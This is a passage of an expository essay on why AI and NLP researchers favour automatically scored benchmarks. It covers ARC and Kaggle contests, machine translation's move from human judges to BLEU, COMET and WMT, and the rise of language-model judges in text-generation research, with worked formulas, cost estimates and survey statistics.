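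Scores are useful outside the contest too. In 2024 ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard for systems that used more computing power than Kaggle allowed. It had no prizes, but researchers still entered, and Berman came first. A team called MindsAI had the highest score in the main contest that year, 55.5%, but gave up its claim to a prize by not publishing its code. By the end of 2025, four leading AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) had reported ARC scores when they released models. A company can run the puzzles on a new model and compare its score with its rivals' scores, which it can't do with a panel's opinion of a paper.

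These advantages fit two of the rival explanations for avoidance: fast feedback and professional reward.

### A definition that leaves out the judges

Kaggle was built around automatic scores. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), its founders set out in 2010 to create a site where people compete for the best solution as "measured by a specified metric". In 2025, Sculley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Kaggle, defined an AI competition as a task with "an objective evaluation function" that independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period. This definition excludes contests decided by a panel's opinion.

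Sculley and colleagues argue for such competitions mainly because of leakage, which happens when a system has access to information about the test that it should not have. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, so a published test may end up in their training data. They recommend treating any test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. A contest can avoid the problem by giving a new, hidden test to thousands of teams at once.

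This is a good argument for fresh tests, but it does not show that a program must do the scoring. Their remedy also requires a function that ranks the answers, although one reason they give for a crisis in evaluation is that the tasks people now set for AI systems typically have no well-defined right answer. For an essay or a design, somebody must first supply that function, and it may be only a proxy.

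Some contests make automatic scoring possible by using people's judgements as the answer key, as ImageNet did. In the WSDM Cup, teams built programs to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and the organisers tested the programs on votes that people cast after the deadline. The contest therefore measured how well programs predicted votes rather than how well they answered questions.

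The definition also affects what later studies can find. Sculley and colleagues call for research across many competitions, partly to learn whether some kinds of problem are underrepresented, but a researcher who used their definition to select the contests would exclude every judged one.

Two contests gave their official results late but let teams practise on older examples with known answers. CAFA 5, a contest to predict what proteins do, drew 1,625 teams although the final result had to wait months for laboratories to publish new findings. The Konwinski Prize froze its entrants' programs for three months, then tested them on software problems that had appeared in the meantime. The CAFA turnout suggests that a slow official result need not put people off if they can measure their own progress, which BASALT's contestants could not do.

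### Why the typical contest matters

Famous scored contests can draw thousands of teams, and almost any contest with human judges would look neglected next to them. A forecasting contest set by the trading firm Jane Street attracted over 3,700 teams. Albumentations' *BirdCLEF+ 2026* lists 4,094 teams for a contest to identify animals from sound recordings, with only $50,000 in prizes.

But almost any scored contest would look neglected too. Across machine learning contests in 2025, the median number of teams was 36 and the mean was 351. A few very large contests can produce such a gap. If nine contests have 36 teams each and a tenth has 3,186, the median is 36 and the mean is 351. A judged contest with 200 teams would then be well below the mean but more than five times the median. BASALT's 37 teams in 2021 looked few beside Diamond's 59, but they would have been close to the 2025 median.

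Most contests also offer little prize money. Codabench, a platform where researchers can set up their own contests, reports that people created 519 public contests there in 2025 and another 100 on its predecessor, CodaLab. Participants won $269,000 in total, an average of about $430 per contest if that sum covers both sites.

Publicity and timing also distort the counts. Bönisch and Losaria find that Kaggle grew from 4.2 million registered users in March 2020 to 13.3 million in May 2023, so a later contest has a much larger pool of possible entrants. They also match sudden rises in registrations to particular events. On one day in April 2011, around the time of the Heritage Health Prize, 889 people joined Kaggle, compared with an average of 30 a day over the preceding 90 days. A judged contest should therefore be compared with a scored one from the same year, with a similar prize and promotion.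 The large totals from Jane Street and BirdCLEF+ can't show a gap between the two kinds of contest, because both totals are from the scored kind.

### Judged contests for any host

Kaggle also runs hackathons, where people judge each team's project and written account of it. *Kaggle Chronicles*, an entry in the Meta Kaggle Hackathon, shows how much work an entry can involve. Bönisch and Losaria worked with an archive of about 5.9 million shared programs and some 300 gigabytes of data, and produced a long paper, a video and a separate write-up. They had no way to check partway through whether the judges liked their work. Each hackathon entry counted, like each ARC paper, therefore represents much more work than an upload.

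In March 2026 Kaggle let any organisation or individual host a contest in this format. Lee and Howard (2026), in *Now anyone can host a global AI challenge*, announced free tools for collecting write-ups, displaying projects and managing judges, with prize pools of up to $10,000. They explained that people increasingly show their skills by building whole applications with language models, as well as by training models to make predictions. An application has to be useful and pleasant to use, which is hard to capture in a formula.

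Addison Howard, one of the two, had also co-written the 2025 paper whose definition excluded judged contests. The new announcement calls hackathons "professional-grade AI competitions". Kaggle's staff evidently thought a contest could be worth running without an objective function.

The new tools may lead to some judged contests that would not otherwise have taken place. Hosts no longer have to build a system for submissions and judging, but they still have to find judges with time to assess each project. Lee and Howard's announcement is evidence that hosts are interested, but it gives no entry counts for earlier hackathons, so it doesn't show how many teams will enter. The $10,000 limit would also make a comparison with BirdCLEF+ unfair. It would be better to compare these contests with small scored contests on the same site, which have equally modest prizes and publicity.

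## Machine translation before and after the BLEU score

Machine translation researchers relied mainly on human judges until about 2002, and since then they have relied mostly on an automatic score. They kept working on translation, so any avoidance here consists of reporting a proxy instead of human judgement.

### How ARPA's evaluators rated translations

In 1991 DARPA began funding three translation projects. IBM's Candide learned statistics from French and English text, Pangloss used linguistic knowledge to translate Spanish, and Dragon Systems' Lingstat combined the two approaches to translate Japanese. DARPA wanted to compare the three systems even though they translated different languages.

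In 1992 a panel of professional translators graded machine translations on a US government scale meant for human translators. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that it was very hard to find enough experts who could spare a week or more, and harder still to get them to agree. The organisers replaced the panel with ordinary English speakers who did not need to know the source language.

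These evaluators rated two qualities from 1 to 5. For adequacy, they looked at a professional translation that the organisers had cut into fragments, and rated how much of each fragment's information the machine's version contained. For fluency, they rated whether each sentence of the machine's version read like good English, without seeing the professional one. If a passage received ratings j₁ to jₘ, its score was

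score = (1/m) · Σ (jᵢ − 1)/4,

which runs from 0 to 1. In January 1994 Candide scored 0.64 for adequacy and 0.52 for fluency. A third test measured how many multiple-choice questions a reader could answer from the translation.

In the January round, 30 people each spent a day making an average of 769 judgements, about 23,000 in all. At eight hours a day, that is 240 hours of work, close to the 273 hours that judges spent on the 2022 Minecraft contest. White and colleagues found that the scores also depended on the rater, the text and the text's position in the booklet. For the next round, from August to November, they used 100 texts per language instead of 20 and collected about 5,400 judgements on each system instead of 1,100. At January's pace, judging one system would have taken one person seven days.

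The extra work may have achieved little. White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, found that each system's scores varied as much as before, apparently because the evaluators differed, and concluded that 20 texts might have been enough. The new evaluators were also stricter about fluency, which made the systems seem less fluent than in January. White discovered this by checking how the new evaluators had rated some of January's translations.

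White and Taylor (1998), in *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*, describe the method as expensive but give no dollar figure. They attribute the expense to the subjectivity of the judgements, which forced the organisers to use many translations, control texts and raters.

Human evaluation also narrowed what the programme measured. The organisers expected most translation systems to be used with a person's help, but they stopped testing them that way because they could not separate the machine's contribution from the translator's.

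### How BLEU computes a score

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". It compares a system's output with one or more professional translations, called references. Papineni (2002) described BLEU as "cheap, fast, and good".

For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the fraction of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. Papineni meant single-word matches to reflect adequacy and longer matches to reflect fluency, the two qualities ARPA's evaluators had rated.

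A plain fraction would be easy to cheat. The output "the the the the" would get four out of four against any reference that contains "the". BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference:

pₙ = Σ min(count in output, count in reference) / total n-grams in output,

where the sum covers every distinct n-gram in the output. If the reference contains "the" twice, the silly output now gets two out of four.

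A system could still cheat by translating only the words it was sure of. The brevity penalty guards against this. If the output has c words and the reference has r, then

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

The final score multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the four fractions:

BLEU = BP · exp( ¼ · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) ).

An ordinary average would mostly reflect single-word matches, because long matches are much rarer. The BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100.

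Suppose the reference translation is "the minister resigned on Friday because of the scandal". The table shows a good paraphrase and a translation that gives the wrong cause.

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| because of the scandal the minister stepped down on Friday | 8/10 | 5/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0.35 |
| the minister resigned on Friday because of the weather | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 0.86 |

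Neither output is shorter than the reference, so neither receives a brevity penalty. The false translation scores more than twice as high as the true one. Even the fragment "the minister resigned on Friday" scores higher than the paraphrase. All its n-grams match the reference, and the brevity penalty of e^(1 − 9/5) reduces its score to 0.45.

In practice, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. Every system then loses some credit for legitimate rewording, but the ranking may still be right unless one system rewords more freely than another.

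### What researchers did with a score of their own

Once a group had a test set with reference translations, it could score a new version of its system overnight without human judges. *Machine Translation Evaluation Resources and Methods* (Han, 2016) describes human evaluation as slow, expensive, impossible to repeat exactly, and unusable for tuning a system.

Tuning became important in 2003, when Franz Och published minimum error rate training. The statistical systems of the time chose among candidate translations e of a sentence f by a weighted sum of features,

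ê = argmax Σ λₘ · hₘ(e, f),

where one feature h might measure how natural the English was and another how often two phrases had appeared as translations of each other. Och's method searched for the weights λ that gave the best automatic score on a practice set. The search meant rescoring large numbers of candidates again and again, which no panel of people could have done. An automatic score now helped to build the systems as well as grade them, much as the rewards in the Minecraft diamond contest both ranked agents and trained them.

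It is harder to show that BLEU brought more people into the field. The best available count is in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021), which found 53 papers comparing translation systems at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2010, 45 in 2015, 115 in 2019 and 103 in 2020. The share of papers that used BLEU was about the same throughout, so BLEU can't explain why the number rose when it did. The rise came after 2016, when neural networks were replacing the older statistical systems and the conferences were growing.

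The count also starts eight years too late to show a jump after 2002, and several other things changed around that time. The US standards institute NIST ran evaluation campaigns from 2001 to 2009. The yearly WMT campaign began in 2006 as a workshop on statistical machine translation. From 2007, a free toolkit called Moses let newcomers build a competitive system. Han attributes the field's rapid development since the 1990s to greater storage and computing power and to widely available bilingual text. Government funding had also begun a decade before BLEU. BLEU clearly made each experiment cheaper, but how many researchers it attracted is unknown.

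### What 769 papers reported

Marie and colleagues searched for papers from 2010 to 2020 with "MT" or "translation" in the title, and kept the 769 that compared the quality of at least two systems. They read each one and recorded which metrics it used, whether people had judged the translations, and whether the researchers had tested their results for statistical significance. They also noted whether each paper copied scores from earlier work and, if so, whether the systems had used the same data.

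BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used it with no other metric or human evaluation. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said agreed better with human judgement. Of these, 89% were never used in a translation paper at these conferences other than the one that introduced them.

Significance testing also declined, from a peak of 65% of papers in 2011, with a sharp fall after 2016. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier papers, which had been rare before 2015. Such comparisons save the work of rebuilding a rival's system, but they can mislead. Marie and colleagues took one system's Japanese-to-English translations and raised their BLEU score from 25.5 to 27.8 just by splitting the text into words differently and standardising the punctuation.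 When they replaced a single sentence of the same output with one token repeated 10,000 times, the score fell to 18.7.

The choice of metric could also change which system ranked first. In the 2020 WMT campaign, NiuTrans led the Japanese-to-English task by 1.1 BLEU points, a margin that most papers would have reported as a real improvement. But another system scored very slightly higher on chrF, a metric that compares short runs of characters instead of words, and the human judges also rated that system higher.

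More recent figures show some change. *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) found that 68% of the translation papers at two conferences in 2021 relied on BLEU alone. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers published between 2020 and 2025. It found that 81.5% of the translation papers reported BLEU and about 26% included a human evaluation.

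That 26% is low, but it may reflect a rise rather than a decline. If 82.1% of papers in 2019 and 2020 used only BLEU, at most 17.9% can have used human judges. However, the two studies counted differently. Marie and colleagues excluded human evaluations that looked only at particular kinds of error, and Yang and colleagues included a somewhat different set of conferences.

Translation researchers still use human judges much less than researchers in related fields. After allowing for year and conference, Yang and colleagues found that translation papers were about half as likely as others to include a human evaluation, while papers on summarisation and dialogue were more likely than average to include one. One reason may be that reviewers already accepted a metric for translation.

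### Why BLEU outlasted better metrics

By 2006, critics had shown that BLEU scores might not match human judgments when the systems being compared worked in different ways. Later work, which Kasai and colleagues review, found the same problem as systems improved.

Speed and cost can't explain why researchers kept using BLEU instead of switching to chrF. Both metrics are free and take seconds to compute, and chrF scores are easier to reproduce because they don't depend on how a program splits text into words. A preference for numerical scores can't explain it either, since all 108 rival metrics produced them.

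Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier papers, and that they found a gain of one BLEU point more meaningful than a gain on an unfamiliar metric. Kasai and colleagues think that researchers valued consistency over long periods, and that people building translation systems had no easy way to tell which of the many new metrics to trust. These are informed guesses, since neither team surveyed researchers about their choices.

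Marie and colleagues provide some direct evidence of pressure from reviewers. They quote a 2017 conference review in which the reviewer was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a rival metric but not BLEU. A researcher who expected such a review had good reason to include BLEU, whatever its faults. This supports professional reward as an explanation, though a single review doesn't show how common the attitude was.

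Marie and colleagues note that researchers used to back up BLEU more often with older metrics such as TER and METEOR. COMET, which Ricardo Rei and colleagues introduced in 2020, later became the main metric used alongside BLEU. It is a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. A multilingual language model converts the source text, the output and the reference into lists of numbers, and further layers use these to predict the rating a person would give. COMET can in principle treat "stepped down" and "resigned" as equivalent. Like ImageNet's scoring program, it reuses judgements that people have already made.

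Only 5% of the 2021 papers that Kasai and colleagues examined used COMET or a similar metric. From 2022, COMET was the second most common metric in translation papers, after BLEU. Researchers mostly reported it alongside BLEU, which let them still compare their results with older work.

Kasai and colleagues also tested whether metrics score human and machine writing by the same standard. For each metric, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the score from the text's human rating and whether a machine had written it. Most metrics scored machine output higher than human writing that people had rated equally good, and the problem was worst for metrics that compare the output with a reference, such as BLEU.

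### The yearly campaign with human judges

WMT has kept human evaluation going by organising it for the whole field. Its organisers collect new texts, teams submit translations, and the organisers arrange and pay for people to judge them. A small research group can therefore have its system judged by people without recruiting judges itself.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 campaign covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of the systems, more than the year before, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Professional annotators judged translations for half of the language pairs. For most of these pairs, they marked the errors in each translation and then gave it an overall score. The shared budget did not cover human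 evaluation for the other half, which had only automatic scores.

WMT has grown even though humans judge its entries. The judging happens only once a year, and in the meantime teams can measure their own progress with BLEU and COMET, much as entrants in the CAFA protein contest can measure theirs. This suggests that researchers accept human evaluation under these conditions when someone else runs it.

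WMT also had to improve its human judging. Kasai and colleagues report that professional translators re-rated systems from the 2020 campaign using a detailed scheme, and their ratings produced a substantially different ranking from that of the crowd workers and participants. In 2023 the organisers stopped using Mechanical Turk workers and moved towards professional annotators.

The 2025 results show how far automatic and human rankings can diverge. A few months before the final results, the organisers sent participants *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), an automatic ranking which warned that it might favour systems that produce many candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. Such a system can raise its score by finding translations that the metric overrates. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language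 pair, but human judges placed it considerably below the best systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the judges, finishing in the top group for 14 pairs. The professional human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs.

The organisers use the same human ratings in a second contest, where researchers submit metrics instead of translation systems and the metrics are ranked by how well they agree with people. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference did better on individual passages.

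In 2026 the model judges, language models prompted to grade translations, led on both counts. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, reproduces official results for eight language pairs. The table below gives some of them. The passage column shows how closely the difference between two translations' scores follows the difference between their human ratings. The system column shows how closely a metric agrees with human judges on which of two systems is better and on how certain that is. In both columns 1 is perfect.

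| Metric | Type | Passages | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | model judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | model judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | learned from ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on word pieces | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET XXL | learned from ratings | 0.540 | 0.822 |

The metric spBLEU, a version of BLEU, matched human judgments of translation systems more closely than two versions of COMET, which was meant to improve on BLEU. One possible reason is that developers now use metrics like COMET to train their systems or select their output, which makes a high score weaker evidence of quality. COMET22 still did better than spBLEU on individual passages.

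Good results are possible without the largest commercial models. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters also agreed with human judgments of whole systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did. A research group can run such a model on its own computers as often as it likes.

Human raters are a noisy standard for these metrics. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When the company's model judge scored each translation ten times, the figure was 3.3. This comparison favors the model, because ten people with different opinions will vary more than one program run ten times, and a program can repeat the same mistake every time. Accuracy is more informative. Asked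 which of two translations was better, the model judge agreed with a panel of experts 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores. Three of the ten annotators did better than the model.

Even with model judges, some questions about translation quality still need human judgement. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that ranked the entries in each language pair without any human scores. Translations that people made by correcting an earlier version came first or second in every pair that included them, while those that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The translations written from scratch may really have been worse, or the judge may overrate text that began as machine output. FACET's developers could not settle the question without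 human judgements, so they left it to WMT's official evaluation.

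## Text generation research and the move from human raters to model judges

Text generation covers systems that write summaries, stories, dialogue or answers to open questions. BLEU works even less well for most of these tasks than for translation, because two good stories may share almost no phrases. For a long time researchers had to choose between a poor automatic score and a panel of readers, and many chose the score. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) cites earlier surveys in which almost half of the papers used only automatic metrics. Since 2023 researchers have also been able to use a model as the judge.

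### Evaluation methods from 2020 to 2025

Yang and colleagues collected 14,171 papers from four computational linguistics conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Three language models classified each paper by whether it dealt with text generation and whether it used automatic metrics, model judges or human evaluation. The team took the majority classification, and a fourth model checked it against the paper. They then dropped tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, and kept the 30 most common remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers. Running the models cost about $50.

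The researchers also labelled 110 papers by hand. The models' final labels matched theirs for 95% of papers on the use of model judges and 90% on human evaluation, about as often as two human readers matched each other. On automatic metrics, the labels matched for only 75% of papers, mainly because the models had included papers that people would not have counted as text generation. Later filtering removed many of these.

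About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share with a model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. After adjusting for task, conference and the use of model judges, 2025 was the only year that differed from 2020, and its papers were 14% less likely to include human evaluation.

In 2025, 46% of all papers used a model judge and 16% compared their judge with people, so about a third of the papers that used a judge checked it. The survey's abstract gives a lower figure, "fewer than 8%", because it divides the 254 papers that made this check by all 3,334 papers from all six years, including years when almost nobody used a model judge. Among the 679 papers that used one, 37% checked it. Another 179 papers used both people and a model judge without reporting a comparison, although three-quarters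 of them had used both to measure at least one quality.

### Why two shares of human evaluation disagree

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines long-form generation, which it defines as free-form text other than translations and code. It covers 9,172 papers from 2023 to 2025, and uses keywords and a vote among three language models to identify the long-form papers and those with human evaluation. The table gives the counts for the two largest conferences and the percentages calculated from them.

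| Conference | All papers | Long-form | Long-form with human evaluation | Share of long-form | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2023 | 912 | 289 | 192 | 66% | 21% |
| ACL 2024 | 869 | 275 | 177 | 64% | 20% |
| ACL 2025 | 1,602 | 806 | 351 | 44% | 22% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 1,048 | 355 | 196 | 55% | 19% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 1,270 | 381 | 256 | 67% | 20% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 1,809 | 912 | 376 | 41% | 21% |

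At ACL, the share of long-form papers, which study open-ended text, that used human evaluation fell from 66% to 44% in two years. Long-form papers nearly tripled, from 289 to 806, while those with human evaluation rose from 192 to 351. The 517 additional long-form papers brought only 159 more with human evaluation, or 31%. As a share of all ACL papers, long-form papers with human evaluation stayed near 20%. Researchers did more human evaluation, but it did not keep pace with the growth in tasks that seem to need it.

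Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the drop. Mei and colleagues reread 50 long-form papers that the models had marked as having no human evaluation and found that three did include it. Correcting for that rate would raise the ACL figures to about 68% and 47%. The models also accepted some papers that did not qualify, including 72 of the 356 that the team selected for close reading. That error would affect the trend only if its rate changed from year to year.

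### What researchers say limits them

Counts of papers do not show researchers' motives. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) examined motives directly, through 18 interviews and a survey of 61 people who build or study text generation systems. Almost all respondents said they often used some form of human evaluation, but this could mean reading a few outputs themselves, and only 34% said they often used crowd workers.

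Half of the respondents ranked expert annotators among the top three limits on their evaluations, and 37% ranked the cost of crowdsourcing there. Existing standards and practices were among the top three influences on their choices for 55%. Reporting results in a paper was one purpose of evaluation for 77%. These answers support cost and professional reward as explanations for why researchers avoid benchmarks with no automatic score. One respondent did call automatic metrics "more scalable and objective than human evaluation", which comes close to preferring numbers for their own sake, although it also mentions scale.

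Automatic metrics also influenced which systems human raters saw. Of the respondents who used crowd workers, 47% said they often or always did so only after a system had done well on automatic metrics. A system that readers would have liked might never have reached them if it scored poorly on BLEU. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, so the percentages are only indicative.

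### What a reliable human comparison costs

Suppose readers truly prefer a new system to an old one 55% of the time, and a research team wants to collect enough votes to detect this. By convention, the team accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) call the chance of detecting a real difference the experiment's statistical power.

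1. If the systems are equally good, the new system's share of n independent votes averages 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. The team calls a result in its favour significant if the share exceeds 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n, or 0.5 + 0.98/√n.
2. If the true share is 0.55, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45)/√n, or about 0.497/√n. In 80% of experiments the observed share will exceed 0.55 − 0.84 × 0.497/√n, or about 0.55 − 0.418/√n.
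3. The experiment has the desired power when these two limits are equal. Then 0.05 = 1.398/√n, so n = (1.398/0.05)² ≈ 780.

The price depends on the texts and the readers. If each comparison takes three minutes and readers earn $15 an hour, 780 votes take 39 hours and cost $585, plus any platform fees. Specialists might need ten minutes per comparison. At $33 an hour, the rate Zhou and colleagues paid their interviewees, the same number of votes would take 130 hours and cost about $4,300.

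Many laboratories could afford that once, at the end of a project. But a researcher who wanted to test 20 successive changes this way would pay between $11,700 and $87,000 and wait for the readers each time.

Most published studies are much smaller. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median human evaluation covered 100 texts and only 23% of papers tested their results for statistical significance. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the median was 170 samples. With one independent vote on each of 170 samples, a team would detect a 55% preference only about a quarter of the time, but Card and colleagues show that 100 people are enough to detect a 65% preference. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* points out that an automatic metric may be more reliable than human ratings this sparse. Researchers can therefore have a statistical reason to trust the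 metric as well as a financial one.

### How well papers document their judges

Small samples would matter less if other researchers could repeat the evaluations or combine their results. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers in full and checked each one for 20 details needed to repeat its human evaluation. They expected most papers to report 15 or 16, but the median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13.

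Most papers gave the number of texts (85%) and the number of annotators (77%). The median number of annotators was three. About half included the instructions given to annotators. Fewer than half reported how much annotators agreed with each other, 29% mentioned pay, and fewer than one in ten gave a standard error or confidence interval. None used a power calculation like the one above to choose its sample size. Of the papers that described their annotators, 13% used their own authors, who might recognise their system's output and want it to win.

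These figures are generous, because even a vague mention of a detail counted. They also weaken the view that researchers are giving up a gold standard when they replace human raters with model judges, since the human raters are sometimes three unpaid students with no written instructions.

### How a model judge works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges. In the basic form of the method, a program sends a model a question, two answers and instructions to judge impartially, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the length and order of the answers. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a code for the first answer, the second or a tie, which the program counts as a vote. The model can also grade a single answer from 1 to 10,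 or receive a correct answer to compare with.

A model judge produces an automatic score but, unlike BLEU, needs no reference text, so researchers can use it on stories or advice. It is also cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens (word pieces) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At 2,000 tokens per judgment, 780 comparisons, each run in both orders, would cost about $8, compared with $585 for the readers above.

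To test model judges, Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and random voting would have given 33%. GPT-4's agreement with human voters approached 100% when one chatbot was much better than the other and fell to 70% when the two were close in quality. Most research papers compare a new method with a near rival, so the 70% figure is often the relevant one.

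The study also found several biases:

- When two answers were nearly the same, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and an early version of Claude only 24%. The researchers' remedy was to run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflicted.
- Padding a list with reworded copies of its own items fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%.
- GPT-4 favoured its own answers by about ten percentage points more than people did, and Claude by 25, though the data were too limited to prove a bias.
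- GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. When it first wrote its own solution and then graded against it, that fell to three.

### Where model judges agree with people

Newer judges are much better than older ones at identifying correct answers, but only slightly better at predicting which answers people prefer. Norman and colleagues ran 21 models as judges, including several released in early 2026. On pairs from *JudgeBench* (2024), in which one answer is objectively correct, accuracy rose from 67% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *JudgeBench* originally reported 57% for a GPT-4o judge with a different prompt, little better than chance. On the human votes from the 2023 study, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 83% and 85% of the time. Agreement probably rose so little because people disagree with one another, which limits how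 well any judge can match them.

Raw agreement can also flatter a judge, because two judges who vote at random will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On the human votes, the 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, although their raw agreement was 79% to 85%. The contrast is probably a little unfair to the judges. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. The lower published values must partly reflect ties, which the percentages leave out.

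Model judges' bias towards longer answers has almost vanished in the newer tests, but the order of the answers still affects their choices. GPT-5.4's choices deviated from an even split between first and second position by eight percentage points, and a small model, Qwen 3 8B, deviated by 19. Despite this bias, Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts every time it repeated the test.

Results vary just as much by subject. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests knowledge of obscure facts, a GPT-5.6 Sol judge matched human labels 90% to 93% of the time and ranked four models in the same order as people did. It was slightly too lenient towards all four, and most lenient towards GPT-5.6 Sol itself, by two percentage points.

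Model judges did less well on legal reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three model judges rate analyses of European human rights cases. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). But the people also hardly agreed with each other on how comprehensive an analysis was (0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If single ratings are that unreliable, the average of three has a reliability of about 3 × 0.09/(1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23, and even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only √0.23, or about 0.48.

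Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found a similar spread with older models on 20 datasets. GPT-4o's ratings of recipes correlated with people's at 0.78. On medical safety its agreement with people was no better than chance, and on one set of conversations rated for safety it was worse than chance. All the models matched non-experts better than experts. In the validation results Yang and colleagues gathered from 70 papers, model judges did moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

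A check on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, and the checks differ greatly. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research ethics, had three people label 1,000 responses. *MetaSteer* (2026), a method for steering a model's behaviour, compared its judge with one postgraduate student on 50 outputs and found an agreement of 0.70. With so few outputs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. A survey that records only whether a paper made a comparison would count both as validated.

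### Avoidance or a cheap approximation

The spread of model judges could mean that researchers have found a new way to avoid human judgement. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, 246 of the 679 papers that used a model judge had no human evaluation. In question answering, human evaluation dropped sharply as model judges spread.

But the same survey also offers evidence that model judges aren't simply replacing human raters. About 64% of papers with a model judge also used human raters, compared with about 48% of other papers. After adjustment for year, task and conference, papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation. Model judges could still be replacing some human raters, since careful researchers may use every method available, and some of them might have recruited more people if they had had no model judge. Mei and colleagues also found that papers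 in which people and model judges rated the same qualities had become more common, although their share at EMNLP rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and then fell to 12%.

A model judge that only roughly matches people's votes can be good enough for everyday decisions. Suppose again that people prefer a new system 55% of the time, and that the judge matches their votes 80% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. The judge will then pick the new system in 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53% of comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 2,180 verdicts instead of 780, which costs about $22 at the earlier price. But more verdicts cannot correct a systematic bias. If a bias toward the old system's style also shifts three percentage points of the verdicts, the result will be a tie however many comparisons the judge makes, and the bias can be found only by checking the verdicts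 against people's votes.

The growth of long-form research favours the approximation reading. Long-form papers nearly tripled at ACL in two years, which should not have happened if researchers avoided every task without a ready-made score. The popularity and commercial importance of chatbots must explain much of this growth, but model judges made the work practical for groups that could not pay for thousands of votes. Researchers adopted these judges even though their verdicts are subjective and can change with the prompt, whereas BLEU gives everyone the same score for the same text. That choice fits a need for fast and cheap feedback better than a taste for objective figures.

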